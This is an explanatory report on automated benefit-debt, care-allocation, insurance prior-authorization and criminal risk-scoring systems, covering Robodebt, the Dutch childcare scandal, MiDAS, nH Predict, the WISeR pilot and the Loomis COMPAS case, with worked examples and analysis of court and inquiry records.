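Between July 2015 and November 2019, Australia's government ran an automated scheme to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The scheme, known as Robodebt, used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. The software compared the earnings people had reported while claiming benefits with the earnings their employers had reported to the tax office. By law, the benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but employers reported a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year. If the two records differed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

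Priya is an invented student, and the benefit rules in this example are simplified. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight. She can earn $300 a fortnight without losing any of it, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Priya works full time for 13 fortnights without claiming anything. She then stops work to study, claims the benefit and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Her employer tells the tax office that it paid her $26,000 that year.

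| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights working | 13 fortnights studying |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | No claim | $150 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | $350 |

Priya owes nothing, but the agency bills her 13 times $350, or $4,550, plus a 10% penalty. If she logs on and correctly confirms that she earned $26,000, she gets the same bill.

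Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and few people on benefits do. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the public inquiry into the scheme. In an article republished by Austaxpolicy, he reported that among people with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year.

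### Who had to prove what

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which could compel evidence, reported that before Robodebt the government had matched benefit and tax records for years but treated a mismatch only as a reason to look further (overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted each person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. They used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement.

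Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Many letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact. By late January 2017, the agency had used income averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had put through the online system.

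The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

### What Australian officials knew

Officials identified the central fault in robodebt before the scheme began. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recounts that in November 2014, a policy manager at the Department of Social Services wrote that the proposal was "flawed" because the law required the department to assess income fortnight by fortnight. The department's lawyers raised the same concern. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. But the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention income averaging and claimed that no legislation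 was needed. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, had opened an inquiry. Senior officials falsely told him that the scheme had changed since the 2014 legal advice. In April 2017 he reported that the scheme calculated debts accurately from the available information, and ministers cited his report against their critics for the next two years.

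The Federal Court of Australia noted that members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The agency corrected those debts and did not appeal, but it kept averaging. Because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, other claimants could not easily learn that people with debts like theirs had won.

In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the department left the advice in draft. The scheme ended only after two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took the government to court in 2019. The agency recalculated Masterton's debt as zero, which avoided a ruling in her case. But the government's most senior legal adviser then confirmed that averaging alone could not prove a debt, and in November the government conceded Amato's case.

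The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) investigated six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled other officials while they prepared the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It classed both acts as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit some of the key evidence.

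It cleared the other four of corruption, including Scott Morrison, who took the proposal to Cabinet as minister and later became prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal warning had disappeared. The two findings are compatible, since a minister can neglect his duty without being corrupt.

### Two settlements of one lawsuit

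In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy approved a $112 million settlement of a class action over Robodebt, on top of refunds. He called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but saw little evidence that officials had actually known it was unlawful, and wrote that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two claimants sought to appeal against the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation, which Attorney-General Rowland announced in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*. Justice Jonathan Beach approved the deal in June 2026. He wrote in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) that keeping the scheme running after 2017 was "clearly disreputable" and that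 the case for deliberate or reckless misconduct was stronger for those years than for 2015.

Both judges had to decide only whether a settlement was fair, and neither held a trial on what officials knew. Beach drew heavily on the Royal Commission's report, so his remarks do not independently confirm it. The main change between the two judgments was in the documents available to the claimants.

Claimants who repaid an averaged debt can take a fixed $1,750, with some exceptions. Those who paid nothing can receive $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness. Some bereaved relatives can also claim for deaths to which a Robodebt materially contributed. People who answered the first letter with payslips receive nothing, since the agency based any debt on their real income.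 Beach considered this fair, though these people also had to do the agency's work of gathering evidence of their income.

About 125,000 people have registered, and AAP puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion (*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, 2026). That figure seems to include the $1.76 billion of withdrawn debts. If so, most of it is money the government had no valid claim to. Services Australia expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start individually assessed payments in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). The company that funded the appeal was awarded $35 million from the compensation and has gone to the appeals court over its payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026).

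### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount later. Between 2004 and 2019 it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay thousands of euros, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Reuters' *Dutch government could resign on Friday over childcare subsidies scandal* (2021) gives an earlier estimate of around 10,000 families, some of whom went bankrupt or divorced. The cabinet resigned the week the Reuters article was published.

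The debts were ruinously large because of the repayment rule, not because of the discriminatory algorithm that many accounts blame. Suppose a year of childcare cost €20,000 and the allowance covered 75%, or €15,000. The parent should have paid the remaining €5,000 but paid only €4,500. A proportionate rule would have recalculated the allowance as 75% of the €19,500 actually spent, and she would have repaid €375. Under the tax office's "all or nothing" approach, she had to repay the full €15,000.

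A committee of the Dutch House of Representatives examined this approach in *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). It found that the law was rigid and had no hardship clause, but that administrative courts had for years applied it more harshly than it required. In October 2019 the country's highest administrative court began allowing proportionate repayment, although parliament had not changed the law. Officials had made matters worse by pursuing whole groups of parents, knowing that some were law-abiding. They also refused payment plans to anyone they considered guilty of malice or gross negligence.

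From 2013, the Dutch tax office used a machine-learned risk model to score benefit applications, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

Nationality also mattered outside the model, because officials used it when looking for organised fraud. Dual nationality was a reason for suspicion, NL Times (2020) reported. A system can therefore stop scoring nationality while the people around it continue to use it. (The model was separate from SyRI, a Dutch fraud-detection system that a court stopped in 2020.)

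The 2020 committee did not investigate risk profiles that used nationality, because they were outside its remit. A second committee later considered risk-based checks across the benefits system. Its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024), concluded that these checks had violated the rights to privacy and equal treatment. The committee also criticised the "business cases" that agencies used to justify anti-fraud work. Agencies counted on the money they would recover, which gave them a reason to find fraud even where there was none.

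Dutch officials also had early warnings. In August 2013, staff at the social affairs ministry pointed out that full repayment was a harsh penalty for parents who did not know the rules. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of several hundred families in 2017, but ministries regarded the families' case as isolated and already resolved.

DutchNews reports that social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. That number alone does not show how many removals the debts caused, since some of the families may have had other serious problems.

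### MiDAS: fraud by default

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, software that could decide someone had committed fraud without an employee reviewing the case. A federal appeals court summarised the claimants' account of how it worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When an employer's records conflicted with a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account the claimant no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. It also spread earnings evenly over several weeks, as Robodebt did.

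At that stage of the case, the court had to assume the claimants' allegations were true, so its summary is not a finding of fact. The penalties are not in dispute. Michigan could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a debt of $5,000 plus interest.

The agency later reviewed its fraud findings from this period. Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018.

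| Who made the finding | Findings | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software with some staff involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 of the 62,784 findings (70%) were wrong. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 automated findings. An error here means that the agency could not support its finding of fraud, so some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. Comparing the two rows is not a fair test of human review, because staff may have handled different kinds of cases. Even so, the 44% error rate with staff involved suggests that the agency's standard for fraud was at fault, not only the lack of staff involvement.

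Claimants sued Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. That October, the US Department of Labor told all states that a computer match alone could not establish fraud. Michigan never held an inquiry as powerful as Australia's, so much less is known about what its officials understood at the time. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the state's Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages for violations of due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. The state then settled for $20 million.

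### Formulas for care at home

In January 2016, Arkansas changed how it allocated help with washing, dressing and eating to disabled and older people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously used their own judgment to decide how many hours each person needed. Under the new system, a nurse filled in a long questionnaire, and software used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with a set number of hours that the nurse could not increase.

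Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her home care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. He also described an assessor who recorded that another person had no foot problems because the foot had been amputated. Court testimony revealed that the software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced the hours of many people with the condition.

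Arkansas lost two cases over its formula for allocating home care hours. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), a federal judge found that the state's letters violated due process because they did not adequately explain the cuts in hours. In 2018 a state judge struck down the system because officials had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. Neither ruling prohibits states from allocating care by formula. The state's aim was reasonable, since nurses using their own judgment can give different hours to people with similar needs. But when a formula sets hours by group, a nurse who sees that someone cannot get out of bed alone cannot correct a mistaken allocation.

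Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A court ordered its release. The claimants' experts then found that the developers had discarded about two thirds of their records as incomplete or implausible and built the formula on the rest. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge ruled that the budgets violated due process because the formula was unreliable and people had no fair way to challenge the results.

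Australian officials had received written advice that averaging was unlawful, whereas the home-care agencies seem not to have understood their own formulas well enough to see the faults.

### Software, law, targets and proof

One way to separate the causes is to imagine clerks following the same instructions by hand.

| Case | What the clerks would still get wrong | What the software added |
|---|---|---|
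| Robodebt | Every averaged debt | Speed and scale |
| Dutch allowance | Full repayment for small errors | A discriminatory choice of whom to check |
| MiDAS | Treating silence as fraud | Tens of thousands of findings without staff |
| Arkansas | Hours fixed by group | Coding errors |
| Idaho | Budgets based on poor data | Little beyond the formula itself |

A clerk averaging Priya's income by hand would have sent her the same false bill. Robodebt had ordinary software faults, such as counting some earnings twice, but fixing them would not have made averaging lawful. Automation mainly changed the volume. Officers had reviewed about 20,000 files a year, while from September 2016 the agency sent 20,000 notices a week. At the old pace, reaching 433,000 people would have taken more than 20 years, and tribunals might have stopped the practice long before then.

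In the Dutch case, an unbiased model would have spread the checks more fairly, but a parent who was €500 short would still have owed €15,000. With proportionate repayment, the use of nationality would still have been illegal, but being singled out would have cost her €375. The repayment rule therefore explains most of the financial ruin, and the model helps to explain who suffered it. The software was responsible for more of the harm in Arkansas and Idaho, where its formula set how much care people received.

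In Australia and Michigan, the burden of proof mattered as much as any calculation. Both agencies treated a failure to reply as confirmation. People fail to answer letters because they have moved, are ill or do not understand what the agency wants, so the procedure worked worst for those least able to defend themselves. Before Robodebt, an officer who got no answer could ask the employer, but that cost money, and the expected savings depended on removing such work. Governments are entitled to recover real overpayments, and a savings target does not make a debt false, but it gives officials who have promised the money in advance a strong reason not to check whether it is owed.

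Only two of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations deal expressly with automated decisions. Many of the others concern legal advice, Cabinet papers, the Ombudsman and the treatment of claimants. The Australian Government has accepted 56 of the 57, some only in principle.

### The cases nobody investigates

Official findings can be wrong. The Australian Ombudsman's 2017 report cleared Robodebt because officials withheld the truth from him. The 2020 Dutch committee also complained that ministries had given it late or incomplete information. An inquiry held after a scandal can instead be too harsh, because warnings that look decisive in hindsight may have been a few emails among thousands.

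Inquiries and lawsuits mostly follow failures, so researchers also cannot tell from these records which features make such systems dangerous. Some successful systems may share the features blamed here. Tax authorities in many countries, for example, send estimated bills to people who do not file a return. These bills also put the burden of proof on the individual, yet most cause no scandal. To find out why, researchers would need to compare the failures with similar schemes that worked, and to know how many false debts officials raised when they did the calculations themselves.

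## Court and public records: algorithms that limit health coverage

The agencies that raised false benefit debts were public bodies with savings targets. In US health insurance, private companies often decide which treatments a public programme will pay for, and their income can depend on those decisions. The best records of how they make them come from a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth and from a federal pilot called WISeR.

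### Who gains from a refusal

Prior authorization requires a doctor to get an insurer's approval before the insurer will pay for a treatment. The doctor sends a request with the patient's records, and a reviewer checks them against the insurer's criteria. If the reviewer refuses, the patient can still have the treatment but must usually pay for it. The practice has a medical purpose as well as a financial one, because unnecessary surgery exposes patients to risk without helping them. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorization can steer patients away from unnecessary treatments but can also delay necessary ones.

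Older Americans can choose between two forms of Medicare. Traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and has rarely required approval in advance, known as prior authorization. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the benefits and use prior authorization widely. The government pays these insurers a set amount for each member, so within limits they keep what they do not spend on care. If a nursing facility costs $500 a day, ending a stay ten days early saves the insurer $5,000, whether or not the patient is ready to go home. Insurers have some reason to be careful, since a patient who falls at home may need another expensive hospital stay. But the patient's pain and the work her daughter misses to look after her do not reduce the insurer's profit.

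Paying doctors for each service has the opposite fault, because they earn more by doing more. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a manual from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, attributes unnecessary treatment and a higher risk of fraud to this arrangement. A fair assessment of the software therefore can't assume that doctors' requests are always right.

### How nH Predict estimates a stay

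After a hospital stay, many older patients need weeks of nursing or physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility. NaviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, reviews this care for UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans. It uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay, how much they will recover and what help they will need at home, based on the experience of similar patients.

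UnitedHealth Group gives its account of the tool in a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators (nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals) work with patients and facilities. They use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to stay in the facility. Coordinators can extend a stay but cannot end coverage. They refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physician medical directors, who decide by applying Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. The company says that these physicians do not rely on nH Predict when they refuse coverage, and that coordinators stopped using it for prior authorization in May 2023.

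Even if all of this is true, the tool could affect who loses coverage. Suppose Walter, who is 84, enters a facility with a broken hip. nH Predict estimates a stay of 17 days because that is typical of similar patients, so his coordinator schedules a review for day 15. Walter needs longer because he has had an infection and lives alone. A physician who has never seen the estimate might still end his coverage on day 16, when without the estimate his case would have been reviewed later. Even if the estimates are accurate on average, many patients who recover more slowly will be reviewed early. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment, and the filing does not show that any real patient lost coverage in this way.

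The length of past stays is also a proxy for how much care people needed. If insurers stopped paying for some earlier patients too soon, a model trained on those stays would treat short ones as normal.

### The Lokken lawsuit and the 90% figure

The estate of Gene Lokken and other patients or their representatives sued UnitedHealth in 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny coverage, although it had promised in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide. They want to represent everyone who lost benefits in this way since November 2019.

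The "90% error rate" that news reports often attribute to nH Predict is an allegation from the complaint, and it refers to the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Most patients never appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, and patients appeal 100 of them and win 90. From the appeals alone, we can tell only that the insurer was wrong in somewhere between 9% of cases, if all the unappealed denials were right, and 99%, if they were all wrong. Appeals also test the decision to end coverage rather than the tool's estimate, and a patient may win by supplying evidence that the first reviewer did not have.

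The patients also point to a rise in denials. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise is a reason to investigate, but it can't isolate the software's effect, because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived at the same time and stricter human reviewers could have produced the same rise.

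### What the court can decide

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides many claims under state law. Resolving them would have required him to decide whether patients were entitled to more care and whether the clinical decisions were reasonable. He let two claims continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. To resolve these, the court only has to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it promised in its own documents.

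UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians. The court refused, and in March 2026 it ordered the company to hand over much, but not all, of what the patients wanted.

| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents that discuss or analyse nH Predict, including its goals and expected benefits | The tool's data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
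| Its AI Review Board's records on the tool | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |
| Savings it expected on care after hospital when it bought naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
| Pay, evaluation and disciplinary records of coordinators and medical directors who recommend such care | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth staff |

The pay and disciplinary records may matter most. If coordinators risked punishment for letting stays run past the estimate, they would have had little real freedom to depart from it. The company's account would be much more convincing if they faced no such pressure. The court also allowed the patients to see policies from 2017 onwards, so they can compare UnitedHealth's practice before and after it adopted the tool.

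When the court issued this order, it had not certified the case as a class action or decided whether the software had replaced physicians. Even a final judgment may not settle whether patients were refused care they needed. The patients could win by showing that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who would decide, without showing that the estimates were too short, and UnitedHealth could win even if its physicians had refused necessary care.

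### A doctor behind every denial

The defence that a physician makes the decision depends on how carefully the physician reviews the claim. In 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx, software used by another large insurer, Cigna. PxDx checked whether the test or procedure on a claim was one that Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, a doctor could sign the denial without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

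Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for routine, low-cost tests and does not stop anyone from getting care, because it reviews claims after treatment. Review after treatment differs from prior authorization, but it can still leave a patient with an unexpected bill. A fixed list may also lead to the correct decision on most mismatches, but the doctor's signature adds no protection in the other cases, because a doctor cannot notice an unusual reason for a test in 1.2 seconds.

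### WISeR: a share of the savings

In January 2026, CMS greatly expanded prior authorization in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR. The pilot is due to run for six years in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, cites an estimate that the pilot affects 6.4 million people, nearly one in five of those with traditional Medicare. According to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), it targets 41 types of service that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud, waste or abuse. The most common is the epidural steroid injection for back pain.

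In each state, one technology company reviews the requests, and CMS encourages it to use AI. A doctor can also treat the patient without submitting a request first, but the company then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it, so the doctor risks not being paid.

CMS pays the companies only for refusals. To calculate the payment, it starts with what Medicare typically spends when a patient in that area receives the service. It then subtracts a discount, based on the 2025 denial rate, for claims that Medicare would have refused anyway, and pays the company 25% of the rest. A quality score for accuracy and speed can reduce the payment. The table shows an invented service with a typical cost of $1,000 and a discount of 4%.

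| Result of a request | Payment to the company |
|---|---|
| Approved | $0 |
| Refused, quality score 85% or more | $240 |
| Refused, quality score 60–84% | $228 |
| Refused, quality score below 60% | $216 |
| Refused, then reversed on resubmission or appeal | $0 |

Poor quality costs a company little under this formula. A company with the lowest quality score needs only 11% more refusals that nobody reverses to earn what it would with a full score.

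CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* describes other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with another clinician. The company must pay for those extra reviews, and it earns at most one payment per patient for each service. If a patient or doctor wins an appeal after CMS has paid the company, CMS takes the money back. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a company from the pilot.

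Together these rules make it unprofitable to refuse a request that the doctor will keep defending. They offer much less protection when the doctor or patient gives up, because the company then earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a correct one unless an audit finds it. Companies that review honestly also need some income, and CMS could pay them for each review so that they don't depend on refusals. It already pays the contractors that handle ordinary Medicare claims according to their reviewing costs.

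Under a further safeguard, doctors who submit at least ten requests in an assessment period and have 90% of them approved can skip the process for at least a year. The company's decisions determine who reaches that threshold, and it earns nothing from exempt doctors. It may lower the threshold but not raise it.

### Whose decision is it?

Four senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether CMS should have sent WISeR to Congress before it began. In May, GAO concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that CMS should have done so.

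CMS's parent department had argued that the notice creating WISeR was only guidance, that companies joined voluntarily and that the coverage criteria stayed the same. GAO answered that doctors in the six states had little choice but to take part. Medicare's ordinary contractors still formally approve or deny each claim, but they must follow the WISeR company's decision. The notice therefore gave the real decision-making power to companies that use a new method and are paid in a new way, which could change the result even if the written criteria stayed the same.

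Medicare had used contingent pay before for auditors who look for overpayments. But those auditors work after the patient has been treated and Medicare has paid, so if they make a mistake, a doctor or hospital may lose money. A similar mistake in prior authorization can leave a patient without care.

GAO only had to decide whether WISeR's effects on coverage could be substantial. It wrote that the effects were unclear, and it did not find that WISeR had harmed anyone.

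### The first three months

Much of what outsiders know about WISeR's operation comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for in March 2026. Cohen (2026), in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, introduced the first 1,000 or so pages that EFF published. A later batch contained letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies, and Hanson reports their contents in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

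| Company and state | CMS's complaint, February or March 2026 | Company's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the required three | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems after a late start and said it was meeting deadlines by 28 February |
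| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters, and denial patterns that "raise questions" | None in the release |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |

CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments if it missed the deadlines for a plan to correct the problem. CMS later required such a plan from Virtix too, for missing the 72-hour limit on decisions, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. The letters show that CMS noticed the failures quickly and acted on them, but the public learned of the letters only because EFF sued.

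About a month before the launch, Innovaccer warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS kept to the start date, so the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready. Yet in March, doctors and their staff in Ohio described patients in tears as they waited for an answer. If Innovaccer kept to its plan, these patients were certain to be approved. Prior authorization can harm patients through delay even when every request is approved.

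The feedback came from people who chose to fill in a form, so it cannot show how common such delays were. A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, which Hanson also describes, is more systematic but still small. Hospitals reported waiting four to eight weeks just to get approval for procedures they used to complete in about two weeks. In *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients make similar complaints, while federal officials defend prior authorization as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs.

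The records also include counts of refusals. EFF reports that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. Critics of the payment formula would expect a high refusal rate, but so would CMS if it had chosen services that doctors overuse. Some requests may also have been refused because they lacked a document. Independent clinicians would have to review a sample of the refused cases to distinguish between these explanations.

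EFF asked CMS for any accuracy or bias tests of the companies' software, but there is still little public information about the AI and how it works. Nobody can yet say whether a questionable denial began with a model's recommendation, a clinician's judgment or a missing form.

### Fewer treatments, but which ones?

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*, they used a large database of electronic health records to compare traditional Medicare patients in the six pilot states with those in all other states and the District of Columbia. They tracked monthly use of the targeted services for two years before the launch and six months after.

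Steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services by about 20%. The researchers also looked at services that CMS had planned to include in WISeR but never did. If something else, such as a shortage of specialists, had reduced treatment in the pilot states, it would probably have affected these services too. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) gives the changes in use before statistical adjustment.

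| Services | Pilot states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services in WISeR | −22% | −4% |
| Planned for WISeR but never included | −2% | +5% |

The last row supports the conclusion that prior authorization caused most of the fall. But use of these services in the pilot states still ended up about 7% lower than if it had followed the trend elsewhere. That gap was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it could also mean that something else caused a small part of the larger falls.

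The effect also faded. Compared with the trend elsewhere, steroid injections were down by about 21% from January to March 2026, but by only about 9% from April to June. For the other services, the reduction shrank from 21% to 18%. The researchers suggest that the companies fixed early problems, that doctors learned what the reviewers wanted, or both. Delay could produce the same pattern. If an injection due in March is given in May, use falls in the first quarter and rises in the second, which makes the first reduction larger and the second smaller. Barnett, who is also a physician, warns that the extra work may eventually change little about who gets care.

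Use can fall without any refusals, since some doctors may have stopped proposing treatments that now required more paperwork. Data from Ohio could help separate the effect of paperwork from that of refusals, because refusals there should have been rare while Innovaccer approved everything automatically.

Neprash says the study cannot answer the key question of whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Suppose doctors in a pilot state would normally have given 100 injections and gave 85. The database would record the same 15% fall whether WISeR saved public money by sparing 15 patients a useless injection or left ten of them without months of relief from pain, and the study does not show which patients went without. Levin-Scherz's title calls the lost treatment "low value care", which is a reasonable description of the services as a group, but he accepts that some patients might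 benefit from them.

It also compares prior authorization with almost none, so it cannot isolate the effect of AI. Human reviewers working under the same rules might have reduced treatment by as much. To evaluate the software, researchers would have to give similar requests to reviewers with and without it, then check both sets of decisions against how the patients fared.

### Congress and the December deadline

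GAO's decision mattered because Congress has a special procedure for overturning such rules. In July 2026, senators voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the vote followed party lines. A month earlier, however, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

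The temporary law expires on 11 December 2026. On 8 December, Congress was still assembling a year-end funding deal that included about $20 billion in health measures, according to *Year-end health deal's winners and losers* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Congress had not cut off WISeR's funding by then. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January, and a House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the pilot.

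## Court and public records: scores in policing, sentencing and parole

No court can give a prisoner back the years he has served, whereas a patient who wins an appeal against an insurer may still get the treatment. Criminal law therefore restricts how officials may use evidence about a person. Punishment should not exceed what the offender deserves, and offenders must be able to respond to the material officials use against them. The state also has a duty to protect victims, and a score that understates an offender's risk can endanger them.

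### Loomis and the secret formula

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a background report with Loomis's COMPAS scores, which rated him high risk on all three scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

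In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not test the scores because the vendor kept the formula secret. All seven justices of the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled against him. They reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check its 21 questions and answers, such as the number of his earlier arrests (12).

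Checking the answers used to calculate a score reveals only mistakes in those answers. A defendant listed with 12 arrests who had only 10 can point that out, but without the formula he can't find out how much the difference matters or whether arrests are given too much weight. In Idaho, claimants discovered the flaws in the formula for care budgets only after a court ordered the state to disclose it.

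Loomis also objected that COMPAS describes groups, not individuals. Wisconsin's corrections department acknowledges that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for violence even without a violent offence. The court answered that a judge who weighs the score alongside everything else has more information about the individual. But the score may add less information than it seems to, because it is based largely on criminal history. The judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his own assessment, which also rested partly on Loomis's record, so some of the same facts counted twice.

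The parties disagreed about how COMPAS took Loomis's sex into account. The court accepted the use of sex, reasoning that it makes the scores more accurate. Loomis had not claimed an equal protection violation, and the court did not decide that question.

### Five warnings to judges

The court did restrict how judges may use the score. It called a risk tool "a poor fit" for setting the length of a sentence, partly because future risk does not affect how much blame an offender deserves. Judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to set the terms of probation, and as one factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely in the community under supervision. That last permission largely undoes the ban, because a judge who decides that someone cannot live safely in the community will usually choose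 prison.

The court also required every background report with COMPAS scores to include five warnings:

- The vendor has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet completed a study testing the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- The developers made the tool for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

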